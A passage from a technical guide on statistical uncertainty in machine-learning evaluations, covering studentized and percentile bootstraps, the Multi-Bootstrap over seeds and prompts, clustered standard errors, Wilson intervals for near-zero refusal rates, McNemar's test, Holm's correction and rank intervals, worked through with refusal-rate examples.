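where θ* is the resampled estimate and SE* is the standard error calculated from that same resample. The percentiles of t* replace the multipliers in Student's t table, which are exact only for data that follow a bell curve. If t(p) is the value below which a share p of the t* values fall, and SE is the standard error from the original data, the interval runs from

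θ̂ − t(0.975) × SE to θ̂ − t(0.025) × SE.

In Hesterberg's simulations with strongly skewed data, the studentized interval was the most accurate. A 95% interval should miss the true value 2.5% of the time on each side. With about 100 observations, the studentized interval missed between 2.25% and 2.75% of the time on each side. The percentile interval needed about 2,400 observations to get that close, and the ordinary t interval needed about 4,800.

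The studentized version needs a standard error for every resample. For a mean, the usual formula is enough. For other statistics, the program may have to run a smaller bootstrap inside each resample, so 10,000 resamples with 200 inner ones each take about two million calculations. The studentized interval is also erratic when samples are tiny. With five runs of one method, about one resample in 625 consists of a single run drawn five times, which makes its standard error zero.

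For the gap between A and B, the percentile, basic and BCa intervals are almost identical because the resampled gaps are nearly symmetric. If the intervals differ widely, bias or skewness is probably affecting the result, and BCa or the studentized interval is usually the better choice.

### What the resampled unit decides

All four versions depend on step 1. The interval treats only what the program resamples as random and keeps everything else as it was in the study. Hesterberg's general rule is to resample the way the researchers drew the original data.

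Suppose that all ten models in the example answered the same 100 prompts, and that resampling only the prompts gives a standard error of 3 pp for the gap (this figure is also invented). The three choices of unit give these approximate intervals.

| Resampled | Held fixed | What the interval describes | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The ten trained models | These models on new prompts of the same kind | 1 to 13 pp |
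| Runs | The prompt list | The methods on this list, with new seeds | 2 to 12 pp |
| Runs and prompts | Neither | The methods on new prompts, with new seeds | −1 to 15 pp |

The last row adds the variances for runs and prompts, 7.4 and 9, which gives a standard error of about 4 pp. Only this row's interval includes zero. A researcher could therefore have evidence that the methods differ on this list of prompts, and that these ten models differ on similar prompts, without having good evidence that the methods differ on similar prompts.

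If all ten runs began from one released model, even the last interval describes only the methods applied to that model.

Pooling all 500 of a method's responses and resampling them one by one is pseudoreplication. Each resample contains a nearly balanced mix of runs and prompts, so the interval leaves out much of the variation between runs and between prompts.

### Standard errors for a fixed model

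When the question concerns one trained model, the prompt is the right unit, and a simple formula often makes the bootstrap unnecessary. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger set of possible questions. If each of n independent questions has a score s_i and the average is s̄, the standard error of the average is

SE = √( Σ(s_i − s̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ).

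For n yes-or-no scores with an average of p, the standard error is approximately √(p(1 − p)/n). If a model refuses 20 of 100 prompts, its refusal rate has a standard error of 4 percentage points. Miller considers bootstrapping worthwhile only when the sampling scheme or the statistic is more complicated.

If the model answers each prompt several times, Miller averages the answers into one score per prompt before applying the formula. Treating the answers as separate observations would understate the error, because answers to the same prompt are related. Repeated answers reduce the variance only up to a limit, since some of it comes from the choice of prompts. In an example where prompt difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, two answers per prompt cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two-thirds.

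To compare two models on the same questions, Miller takes the difference between their scores on each question and applies the formula to those differences. As with paired runs, the gain in precision depends on the correlation, here between the two models' scores across questions. *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), Anthropic's summary of Miller's paper, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models on popular tests. If both models have a standard error of 4 pp, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the standard error of the gap between them from 5.7 to 4 pp. A bootstrap gives the same benefit if each resample uses the same questions for both models.

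These formulas leave out variation between training runs, which is correct for Miller's question of which of two existing models is better.

### Related prompts belong together

Both the SE formula and the simple bootstrap assume that the questions are independent. Many tests break this assumption because they include several questions about one passage, or one question translated into several languages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong, so ten questions about one passage contain less information than ten about different passages.

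Miller's remedy is to treat each group of related questions as a cluster and add the shared variation to the standard error:

SE²_clustered = SE² + (1/n²) · Σ_c Σ_{i≠j} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄).

Here s_ic is the score on question i in cluster c, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions within the same cluster. These products are mostly positive when scores on related questions tend to be high or low together, which increases the standard error, and they roughly cancel when the questions in a cluster are unrelated.

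Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Simple standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 |

The correction can change whether a difference is statistically significant. In Miller's fictional comparison on MGSM, one model scores 2.7 points below another. With a simple standard error of 0.9 for each model, the 95% interval for the difference is about −5.2 to −0.2, which excludes zero. With clustered, paired standard errors, the interval is −6.1 to 0.7, which includes zero.

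To account for clustering, the bootstrap draws whole clusters with replacement and includes every question in each drawn cluster. Lists of harmful requests often need this because they contain several rewordings of one request or a template filled in with different details. Suppose a list contains 100 requests in four wordings each, and a model refuses 20% of the 400 prompts. The simple formula gives a standard error of 2 pp. If the model always refuses either all four wordings of a request or none, the list provides only 100 independent observations and the standard error is 4 pp. If responses to different wordings of a request have a correlation of 0.5, the variance rises by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, and the standard error is 3.2 pp.

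Anthropic's summary recommends clustering on whatever the test's creators drew at random, such as the passage. Topic categories usually shouldn't be treated as clusters. If researchers deliberately included 20 prompts from each of five categories and their claim covers only those five, the categories weren't drawn at random, so the bootstrap should keep all five and resample the prompts within each.

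Runs can form clusters too. If researchers fine-tune each of five starting models three times, they have five clusters of three runs, not 15 independent runs. For such nested designs, Sellam and colleagues resample the starting models and average over all the fine-tuning runs from each one.

### The Multi-Bootstrap

Sellam and colleagues developed the Multi-Bootstrap for studies with several trained models and a limited test set, where both the seeds and the test examples are samples from larger populations. They estimate a method's expected score over all seeds and all test examples of the same kind. For each resample, the program draws seeds with replacement and, separately, test examples with replacement. It then scores the model from each drawn seed on every drawn example and averages the results.

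The data form a table with a row for each run and a column for each prompt, and the program draws whole rows and whole columns with replacement. This preserves which responses share a run or a prompt, information that pooling the responses would discard. If a resample includes a hard prompt three times, that prompt counts three times for every run, and an unusual run drawn twice likewise counts twice on every prompt.

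In pseudocode, a comparison of two methods looks like this:

```
A = table of refusal labels for method A (1 = refused, 0 = complied)
B = the same for method B, with the same prompts in the same order
    (each table has one row per run and one column per prompt)

gaps = empty list
repeat 10,000 times:
    rows_A  = draw row numbers of A, with replacement
    rows_B  = draw row numbers of B, with replacement
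              (paired design: rows_B = rows_A)
    columns = draw column numbers, with replacement
    gap     = mean of B[rows_B, columns] - mean of A[rows_A, columns]
    add gap to gaps

interval = 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of gaps
```

The program draws as many rows (runs) or columns (prompts) as the table contains. To resample only runs, it draws rows and uses every column once. To resample only prompts, it draws columns and uses every row once. If some prompts are related, it draws clusters of related prompts and includes all the columns in each cluster it draws.

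Sellam and colleagues proved that the procedure gives the right spread when there are many seeds and many test examples. Their proof covers scores that are averages over examples, such as accuracy or a refusal rate, and they conjecture that the result extends to other common measures. In smaller studies, the procedure overstates one part of the error. The two-level variance formula includes a mixed term for variation specific to particular combinations of run and prompt. Resampling runs counts this term once, resampling prompts counts it again, and combining the two adds it a third time. The previous section's table of runs and prompts gives a standard error of 3.3 pp for one method's mean refusal rate with ten runs and 100 prompts. Counting the mixed term three times would raise that to about 3.5 pp.

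The procedure supports three designs, which differ in how the program draws the seeds.

In a paired design, each run of one method is matched with a run of the other, usually because both started from the same model. The program draws these pairs together, so both methods get the same seeds and the same test examples in each resample.

In an unpaired design, the runs of one method are not matched to runs of the other, so the program draws seeds separately for each method but still uses one shared draw of test examples. Drawing seeds separately assumes that the two methods' seed effects are uncorrelated. If they are positively correlated, the interval is wider than necessary. If they are negatively correlated, it is too narrow, but Sellam and colleagues consider this unlikely.

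Methods A and B need the unpaired design because their seeds are independent, even when two runs have the same seed number. If a researcher paired the runs by seed number and resampled the five differences, the interval for runs alone would be 0.2 to 13.8 pp instead of roughly 2 to 12 pp. It would be wider because A's low rates happen to share seed numbers with B's high ones. If the runs had come in a different order, the same mistake could have made the interval much too narrow.

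The remaining design compares several runs with a baseline that has only one. The program resamples the new method's seeds and the test examples, and treats the baseline's score as fixed. The interval of 1.9 to 2.9 pp for the BERT copies' lead over the original model was computed this way. Sellam and colleagues advise interpreting such results conservatively, because the baseline's variation is unknown.

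"The MultiBERTs: BERT Reproductions for Robustness Analysis" demonstrates the paired and unpaired designs in a study of gender bias using its 25 BERT models. In the test, a system must identify which person a pronoun refers to in sentences about 60 occupations. The bias score is the correlation between a model's tendency to link an occupation with one gender and the actual share of women and men in that job. For each BERT model, the researchers trained five pronoun-resolving systems and averaged their results.

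In the paired comparison, each of the 25 models was trained further on text in which "he" and "she" had been randomly swapped. The average bias score fell from 0.42 to 0.26. Scores varied so much between seeds that the ranges before and after overlapped, but most individual models improved. Resampling seeds and occupations together gave a p-value of 0.001, which here is the share of resamples in which the extra training failed to reduce bias.

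Pairing also helped in a comparison of five models after one and two million training steps. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the longer training raised average accuracy from 83.7% to 84.4%. The resampled averages for the two training lengths overlapped heavily, but the difference was positive in nearly every resample (p < 0.001). On a much smaller test of the same skill, a larger gain of 1.1 percentage points was not significant (p = 0.14).

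For the unpaired comparison, Sellam and colleagues trained 25 new models from scratch on the swapped text and compared them with the 25 that had received only extra training. The new models had a lower average bias score, 0.19 against 0.26. The researchers tested this difference with each choice of unit.

| Resampled | Held fixed | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | The 60 occupations | 0.005 |
| Occupations | The trained models | 0.053 |
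| Seeds and occupations | Neither | 0.132 |

With the occupations held fixed, the difference is good evidence that training from scratch lowers the bias score on these 60 occupations. The evidence that it would do so on other occupations is weak, and a paper that resampled only the seeds would not have shown that weakness.

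## When a bootstrap interval is too narrow

With only a few runs, a bootstrap interval contains the true value much less often than its stated confidence level, and drawing more resamples does not fix this. Intervals are also too narrow when the bootstrap resamples only some sources of variation, or when a refusal rate is close to zero.

### Few runs

Three runs can form only ten distinct resamples. One of them contains the lowest-scoring run three times, with probability (1/3)³ = 1/27, or 3.7%. Since this is more than 2.5%, the 2.5th percentile of the resampled means is the lowest score. By the same argument, the 97.5th percentile is the highest score, so the 95% percentile interval extends from the lowest score to the highest.

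With three runs, the bootstrap interval extends from the lowest score to the highest, so it misses the true median whenever all three scores fall on the same side of it. The probability of this is 2 × (1/2)³ = 25%. In a symmetric distribution the mean equals the median, so the interval covers the mean only 75% of the time. For the three Greek scores of Kirouane and Petrocheilos, the bootstrap interval is 68.7% to 76.4%, while the t interval is about 63% to 85%.

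More runs reduce the problem but do not eliminate it. Hesterberg shows that the data a bootstrap draws from have a variance of (n − 1)s²/n, where s is the usual standard deviation and n is the number of observations. This makes the bootstrap standard error too small by a factor of √((n − 1)/n). The percentile interval also extends only about 1.96 of these standard errors to each side, whereas a Student's t interval uses a larger multiplier to allow for the uncertainty in s. The table shows the combined effect for normally distributed scores.

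| Runs | Factor on the standard error | Multiplier from Student's t | Approximate coverage of a 95% percentile interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.82 | 4.30 | 75% |
| 5 | 0.89 | 2.78 | 85% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 2.26 | 90% |
| 20 | 0.97 | 2.09 | 93% |

Bootstrap intervals can make a small study look more precise than it is. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), which repeats reasoning tests of language models, compares reasoning strategies and reports a median interval width of about 5 percentage points with three runs, 2.28 with ten and 1.70 with thirty. For normally distributed scores, a t interval from three runs is typically about 2.6 times as wide as the bootstrap interval, so an accurate three-run interval would probably have been closer to 13 points wide.

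Hesterberg's expanded percentile interval corrects for both effects by reading off more extreme percentiles. In place of 2.5%, it uses

Φ(−t · √(n/(n − 1))),

where t is the multiplier from Student's t distribution and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. With ten runs this gives the 0.9th and 99.1th percentiles. With five it gives roughly the 0.1th and 99.9th, which are close to the lowest and highest runs. With three runs the correction has no effect, because no resample has a mean below the lowest run.

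### Welch's interval for methods A and B

In the previous section's example, method B's models refused 7 pp more often than method A's over five runs each, and resampling the runs gave an interval of roughly 2 to 12 pp. Welch's t interval is the standard alternative for two sets of independent runs. It allows the methods to have different spreads and uses the standard error

SE = √(s²_A/n_A + s²_B/n_B).

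The t multiplier depends on the degrees of freedom, which measure how much information the data contain about the spread:

(s²_A/n_A + s²_B/n_B)² / [ (s²_A/n_A)²/(n_A − 1) + (s²_B/n_B)²/(n_B − 1) ].

The variances are 26 for A and 20 for B, so the standard error is √(5.2 + 4), or 3.03 pp. With 7.9 degrees of freedom, the multiplier is 2.31, and the interval is 7 ± 7.0, or about 0 to 14 pp. The bootstrap interval excludes zero because it uses a smaller standard error (2.7 pp) and a smaller multiplier (1.96). Papers could therefore report the same ten runs as either a clear difference or a borderline one, though the borderline reading is better supported.

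The t interval assumes that the runs are independent and that their mean roughly follows a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, add that the estimated variance must be independent of the mean. Refusal rates near zero violate this last assumption, because methods with higher rates also tend to vary more.

A bootstrap interval can also be too narrow when a method fails only occasionally. Suppose a method's models refuse 5% of prompts in nine runs out of ten and 90% in the other, so the true mean is 13.5%. Five runs will miss the failure more often than not. When they do, the scores cluster around 5%, and neither a t interval nor a bootstrap interval will reach 13.5%.

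A bootstrap interval can be too narrow even for an average over many tasks. If the program resamples three runs within each task, it multiplies every task's standard error by 0.82, however many tasks there are. Combining tasks brings the average closer to a bell curve but does not correct this shrinkage, so the nominal 95% interval covers about 89% of the time. Some textbooks still favour the bootstrap. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the t interval for scores over seeds but calls bootstrap intervals "often more robust", especially for scores that combine many tasks.

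### Resampling prompts but not runs

Knopov and Shvai simulated two equally good methods on a shared test set to measure how badly intervals from resampled prompts can fail when used to compare methods. When runs differed substantially, resampling only the prompts gave 95% intervals that covered the true difference about 53% of the time. Coverage was no better with twelve runs per method than with two, because averaging more runs also made the interval narrower.

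Resampling runs and items together raised coverage to 83.5% with two runs per method and to 94–95% with five to eight. Coverage was lower when the runs agreed more closely on individual items, at 72.5% with two runs and 90% with five, because there was less item noise to widen the interval. Knopov and Shvai add that if item noise were negligible, the interval with two runs per method would extend from the smallest to the largest of the four gaps between one method's runs and the other's. It would contain zero only if the two methods' ranges overlapped, which happens two-thirds of the time when the methods are identical.

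Resampling at more levels can also make an interval too wide. In the same simulations, the two-level bootstrap's intervals contained the true value 98–100% of the time when item noise dominated, because the method counts some of that noise more than once. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) found a similar trade-off in simulated tests of agents that operate software. Resampling only the repeated attempts gave 86% coverage, which fell to 60% when the scenarios within each app differed. Resampling every level gave 100% coverage, but the intervals were about five times as wide, which can hide a real difference.

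Repeated answers from one model raise the same issue on a smaller scale. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) notes that its bootstrap over problems does not estimate how much the results would change with a fresh batch of model calls. That estimate would have required replicate runs, and the study did not have the budget for them in every condition.

### Zero refusals and other rates near zero

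If a model refuses none of 100 prompts, every resample also contains no refusals, and the bootstrap interval is 0% to 0%. The simple formula √(p(1 − p)/n) also gives a standard error of zero. Yet a model that refuses 3% of similar prompts would produce no refusals in 100 prompts about 5% of the time.

An interval can also have zero width at other scores. In *New Evidence, Same Choice*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that process images and text can identify when a physics question requires another measurement. The researchers correctly resampled whole families of linked questions. One model almost always chose to stop measuring, which was the right choice for half the questions by design, and its reported score was 50.0%, with an interval of 50.0% to 50.0%. The interval shows only that the score did not vary across the families tested, and it could still vary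 across new ones.

The Wilson interval avoids this problem. It includes every true rate that would make the observed rate unsurprising, and it calculates the standard error from that candidate rate instead of the observed one. For an observed rate p from n independent prompts, its ends are

[ p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95%. When p is zero, the lower end is zero and the upper end simplifies to z²/(n + z²). Zero refusals out of 100 therefore give an interval of 0% to 3.7%, and zero out of 50 give 0% to 7.1%.

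The simple formula also fails for rates slightly above zero. If a model's true refusal rate is 3% and the test has 100 prompts, the simple interval misses that rate whenever the model refuses zero or one prompts, which happens 19% of the time. The simple interval's coverage is about 80%, while the Wilson interval's is about 97%. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* also found about 80% coverage at a true rate of 3% in a simulation of its own bootstrap, and it warns that intervals for rates below roughly 10% may be too narrow.

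Rates near 100% cause the same trouble in reverse. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, gives the example of a classifier that finds 88% of 30 relevant texts. The simple interval is 76% to 99.6%, and the Wilson interval is 72% to 95.5%. In Anglin's simulations, the simple interval and the percentile bootstrap were the least accurate methods. Three others did better:

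- the Wilson interval
- the Agresti–Coull interval, which adds two successes and two failures to the data and then applies the simple formula
- the Clopper–Pearson interval, which guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary

Anglin also proposes a bootstrap that adds one or two artificial successes, and an equal number of artificial failures, before resampling. With one of each added, zero refusals out of 100 give an interval of 0% to about 2.9%. This version is most useful for measures that have no Wilson formula, such as the F1 score.

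All of these intervals require independent observations. If five models from separate runs are tested on the same 100 prompts and refuse none, pooling the results as zero out of 500 would give an upper limit of 0.8%, but the study still contains only 100 different prompts. A safer calculation counts the prompts that at least one of the five models refused. Here that is zero out of 100, so the upper limit of 3.7% applies to the five models' average refusal rate on similar prompts. This limit does not rule out that a sixth run could produce a model that refuses far more often.

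### Evidence from small benchmarks

Bowyer and colleagues tested intervals on simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They simulated 80,000 sets of results, with true accuracies drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, 95% intervals from the simple standard-error formula contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained it too rarely, even with 10,000 resamples. When two models answered the same small set of questions, intervals from every method they tried except the Bayesian ones contained the true value too rarely.

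A Bayesian interval is computed by updating a prior with the results. The prior is a distribution that describes which values are plausible before the data are collected. If the prior treats all rates as equally likely, the updated distribution after x refusals out of n prompts is Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x). For zero refusals out of 100, the middle 95% of this distribution runs from about 0.03% to 3.6%, close to the Wilson interval.

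Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single model, and Bayesian intervals for most harder cases. Their main simulations gave the Bayesian method an advantage, because the simulations drew the true accuracies from its prior. With other distributions of true accuracy, the Bayesian intervals' coverage generally did not fall below that of the simple formula, but it was no longer guaranteed to match the stated level.

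In a much larger study, *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), André, Heitz and colleagues started from real results on 24 tasks. Half the tasks involved classifying medical images and half involved outlining organs or tumours, with 19 trained models for each half. For each of the 456 model-task combinations, they fitted a smooth distribution to the real results and treated it as the truth. They then drew thousands of samples from it and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value.

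With ten images, the t interval for the average overlap between a model's outline and the correct one covered 92.5% of the time, compared with 88–89% for the bootstrap. For classification accuracy, median coverage was close to 95% for the Wilson interval, 91% for the percentile bootstrap and 88% for the bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap. BCa was as reliable as the t interval from about 50 images, and the Wilson interval's advantage mattered only below 25. Ten images are still too few to be informative whichever interval is used, because the typical interval for a classification score was about 50 percentage points wide.

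André and colleagues are less worried about the bootstrap than Bowyer and colleagues are, probably in part because they tested different cases. Bowyer and colleagues averaged over all accuracies from 0 to 1, which includes many models near the extremes, where the simple formula and the bootstrap do worst. The trained medical models that André and colleagues tested have a narrower range of scores. A comparison of refusal-removal methods may well involve rates near zero, so Bowyer and colleagues' more pessimistic result is the better guide there.

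The medical study also found no version of the bootstrap that was best for everything. The percentile interval was the most dependable overall, and the basic interval was usually the worst. BCa did well for means but failed badly for medians, where its coverage fell as samples grew. BCa estimates its acceleration by leaving out one observation at a time, and the median then takes at most three different values, which are too few for a good estimate. The widely used Python library SciPy uses BCa by default, so a researcher who uses it to bootstrap a median needs to change the setting.

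Most of the remaining failures came from outliers or classes with few examples. Some formulas guarantee coverage, but the best-known one, based on Hoeffding's inequality, typically gave intervals more than three times as wide as the t interval.

### Related prompts

Resampling whole clusters of related prompts accounts for dependence only if there are enough clusters. A list of 500 prompts built from five templates has only five independent units, so a cluster bootstrap on it has the same weakness as a bootstrap on five runs. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on the clustered standard errors recommended by Miller also contained the true value too rarely on small benchmarks. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every benchmark size, though the data were again simulated from that same model.

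Anglin studied texts written by the same person and found that a formula-based interval needs two corrections. The first replaces the number of texts with the effective number, which is the number of independent texts that would give the same precision. In the previous section's example of 100 requests in four wordings each, the correlation multiplied the variance by 2.5, so the 400 prompts give the same precision as 160 independent ones. The second changes the degrees of freedom of the t multiplier, commonly to the number of clusters minus one.

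Anglin compared two bootstrap methods. The first resamples people and keeps all of each person's texts, while the second, a hierarchical version, also resamples the texts within each person. The hierarchical version was more accurate when each person had written a moderate number of texts, but its intervals were too wide when each had written only a few. A list with three or four wordings per request resembles the case with few texts per person, so resampling whole requests is probably the better choice.

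### Best and worst scores

The ordinary bootstrap does not work for a maximum or minimum, because no resample can contain a value more extreme than those observed. A resample of n runs includes the highest run with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is 67% for five runs and approaches 63% as n grows. The resampled maximum therefore usually equals the observed maximum, and is otherwise lower.

The average lowest result is easier to estimate for a smaller number of runs. With five runs of method A, averaging the lower refusal rate in each of the ten possible pairs of different runs gives 11.8%. Drawing the pairs with replacement would give 12.4%, because the same run can then appear twice. Neither calculation can estimate the lowest of ten runs from only five. If the scores follow a bell curve, the lowest of ten averages 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, or about 7% for method A, but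 that figure depends on the tail of the distribution, which nobody has observed.

Reporting the best of many settings creates a different bias. In the earlier example of twenty equally good settings, whose scores had a standard deviation of 2 pp, the best score was about 3.7 pp too high on average. A bootstrap that picks a new best setting in each resample adds more noise to already noisy scores, so its best scores average about 5.3 pp too high, and the percentile interval moves further from the truth. Subtracting the bootstrap's estimate of the bias, 5.3 − 3.7 = 1.6 pp, removes less than half of the error.

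Specialised methods are designed to correct for the selection. *Does a Developed Comorbidity Index Really Add Value?* (2026) tests one for medical risk scores, where the reported index is the best of up to 100 candidates. Its simulations measure interval coverage and the rate at which the winner is wrongly found superior. For most machine-learning studies, it is simpler to pick the winner on development prompts and then compute an ordinary interval from new runs on new prompts, which avoids the selection bias.

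### Choosing an interval

For small seed sweeps, the t interval is the best default. Hesterberg agrees for small samples in the published version of his guide, but finds the percentile bootstrap more accurate for larger ones. To extend the claim to new prompts, the bootstrap or a statistical model needs a second level that accounts for variation between prompts.

A hierarchical Bayesian model can estimate differences between runs and between prompts together. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek use one that separates an agent's ability from the difficulty of each task and includes a parameter for extra variation between repeated evaluations. Including that parameter markedly improved the fit on both benchmarks they studied. But with only three runs, the data contain little information about the run-to-run standard deviation, so the interval depends heavily on the prior. Researchers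 should report the prior and show how the result changes under another reasonable one.

A paper should show the result of every run, whatever interval it uses. In *Longer Records, Broader Invariance*, Mahmood, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on home-sensor records with five seeds and resampled both seeds and participants. In one experiment, they found that shuffling the order of recent records reduced the models' predictive information by 0.041 units (95% interval 0.025 to 0.058), and that the effect had the same direction in all five seeds. Five seeds are few for a bootstrap, but the agreement across them shows that no single run produced the effect.

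| What the study estimates | Suitable interval | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| One method's mean on a fixed prompt list, few runs | t interval over runs | Misses rare failed runs |
| Difference between two methods, independent runs | Welch's t interval | Misses rare failed runs |
| Difference between two methods, paired runs | t interval over the paired differences | Needs genuine pairs |
| One trained model's refusal rate, independent prompts | Wilson or Bayesian interval | Excludes variation between runs |
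| One trained model's refusal rate, related prompts | Cluster bootstrap, or clustered standard error with a t multiplier | Needs many clusters |
| Methods on new prompts, at least five to eight runs each | Two-level bootstrap | Too wide when prompt noise dominates |
| Methods on new prompts, fewer runs | Hierarchical Bayesian model | Depends on the prior |
| A median over many observations | Percentile bootstrap | BCa is unreliable here |
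| Best or worst of k runs | Average over all sets of k different runs, with every run shown | Needs many more than k runs |
| Score of the best of many settings | Any suitable interval above, from new runs and new prompts | Costs extra runs |

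## Comparing several methods across several models

Many papers compare more than two methods, and some test each method on several base models (the released models that the methods start from). Readers want to know which methods actually differ and whether the ranking would hold for another base model. Separate confidence intervals for each method's score don't answer either question.

### Why a difference needs its own interval

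Two methods can differ significantly even when their 95% confidence intervals overlap. Suppose method A's models refuse 20% of prompts on average and method B's refuse 23%, each with a standard error of 1 percentage point (pp). The intervals are 18.0% to 22.0% and 21.0% to 25.0%, so they overlap. If the estimates are independent, the standard error of their difference is √(1² + 1²), or 1.41 pp. The 3 pp difference is therefore 2.1 standard errors from zero (p = 0.03), and its 95% interval is 0.2 to 5.8 pp.

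If the true rates were equal, A's estimate would have to be too low and B's too high, with the two errors adding up to 3 pp. Checking whether the two intervals overlap ignores how unlikely it is that both errors are large at once. With equal standard errors, the intervals stop overlapping only when the estimates are 3.9 standard errors apart, but a difference of 2.8 standard errors is enough to be significant. *Visual tests using several safe confidence intervals* (2025) describes how practitioners often compare means "by eye" in this way. People who do this will wrongly find a difference between equal methods in only about 0.6% of comparisons instead of 5%, but they will miss many real differences.

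It is also misleading to compare methods by whether each one significantly beats the baseline. If method C beats it by 3.0 pp and method D by 2.5 pp, each with a standard error of 1.41 pp, only C's lead is significant. But that isn't evidence that C is better than D, because they differ by just 0.5 pp.

### Shared prompts and McNemar's test

Researchers usually test methods on the same prompts, so the estimated difference between them is more precise than the formula for independent estimates would give. In this invented example, one model from method A and one from method B answer the same 200 prompts.

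| | B's model refuses | B's model complies |
|---|---|---|
| A's model refuses | 24 | 6 |
| A's model complies | 20 | 150 |

A's model refuses 15% of the prompts and B's refuses 22%. Treating the results as two separate samples gives a standard error of 3.9 percentage points (pp) for the difference and a confidence interval of −0.6 to 14.6 pp. But the models behaved alike on 174 prompts, so the difference on most prompts is zero. Miller recommends taking the difference on each prompt first. This gives a standard error of 2.5 pp and an interval of 2.1 to 11.9 pp, which excludes zero.

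McNemar's test is the standard significance test for paired yes-or-no results. It uses only the prompts on which the models disagree, 26 in this example. If the two models had the same refusal rate, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 6 has a probability of 0.9%. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, gives an approximate version,

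(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c),

where b and c are the two kinds of disagreement. A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and here it is 6.5.

When two methods disagree on only a few problems, the exact version of McNemar's test is safer. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 problems. The new method solves 8 that the old one failed and fails 1 that the old one solved, so the p-value is 20/512, or 0.04. If the new method failed one more problem that the old one solved, the p-value would rise to 0.11.

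Dietterich warns that McNemar's test does not measure variation from the choice of training data or from randomness inside the algorithm, and recommends it for comparing algorithms only when those sources are small. Variation between runs was not small in the reruns of majority-vote training by Xu and colleagues. On the same 175 problems, the first run gained 20 and lost 11, but the next two gained 19 and 18 and lost 29 and 24. None of these splits is significant by McNemar's test. On a list four times as long with the same proportions, the first run's net gain and the second run's net loss would both be significant. Each result would be correct for the model tested but would not establish the effect of the training method.

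Adding up the disagreements from several runs doesn't solve this, because the runs share prompts. *FAER* (2026), which compares ways of choosing training examples, tested three seeds on 256 problems. It averaged the three seeds within each problem and then resampled the problems, rather than treating the data as 768 independent results. This handles the shared problems correctly, but the interval applies only to those three seeds, as the paper states. For a claim about methods, researchers need Welch's interval over runs, or the two-level bootstrap if the claim also covers new prompts.

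### Multiple comparisons

Comparing every pair of five methods takes ten tests. If none of the methods differ, ten independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false positive about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95^10). These tests are not fully independent, because each method appears in four pairs. For five equally precise scores, the actual rate is about 29%, still far above 5%.

Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or less. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. If it is at or below that threshold, the difference is significant, and the researcher compares the next p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests left. This continues until a p-value exceeds its threshold. The researcher then stops and treats that difference and all the remaining ones as not significant.

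| p-value | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | Significant |
| 0.015 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | Significant |
| 0.030 | 0.05/2 = 0.025 | Not significant, so the procedure stops |
| 0.040 | – | Not significant |

Without a correction, all four differences would count as significant. The simpler Bonferroni correction, which uses 0.0125 throughout, would accept only the smallest p-value.

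Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, even when the tests share data. If k of the comparisons are between methods that don't differ, at least k tests are left when the procedure reaches the first of these, so the threshold is at most 0.05/k. The chance that any of the k p-values is below 0.05/k is at most k × 0.05/k, or 5%.

The correction makes differences harder to detect in small sweeps. With ten pairs, the smallest p-value must be below 0.005. If each method has five runs and a run-to-run standard deviation of 3 pp, the gap needed for a first significant result rises from about 4.4 to 7.3 pp. The comparison of ranks described earlier cannot meet the 0.005 threshold with five runs per method, because its p-value is 0.008 even when all five runs of one method beat all five of another. Researchers can keep more power by planning fewer comparisons, such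 as four methods against one baseline, provided they choose them before seeing the results. If they test all ten pairs on each of four base models, they should correct for forty comparisons.

### Putting an interval on a rank

A claim that a method "ranks first" involves all its rivals at once. The bootstrap can put an interval on a rank if it re-ranks every method in each resample:

1. Draw runs with replacement within each method, and draw one set of prompts for all methods.
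2. Recompute every method's mean score and rank the methods.
3. Record each method's rank, and repeat about 10,000 times.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of each method's ranks.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, resampled the 500 software-engineering tasks in SWE-bench Verified and re-ranked the 173 systems on its leaderboard each time. Two systems had tied for first place on the original leaderboard with 79.2%. They came first in only 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the third-place system came first in 26.4%. The 80% intervals for both leaders ran from rank 1 to rank 6. These intervals don't include variation between runs, because each system had one fixed set of results.

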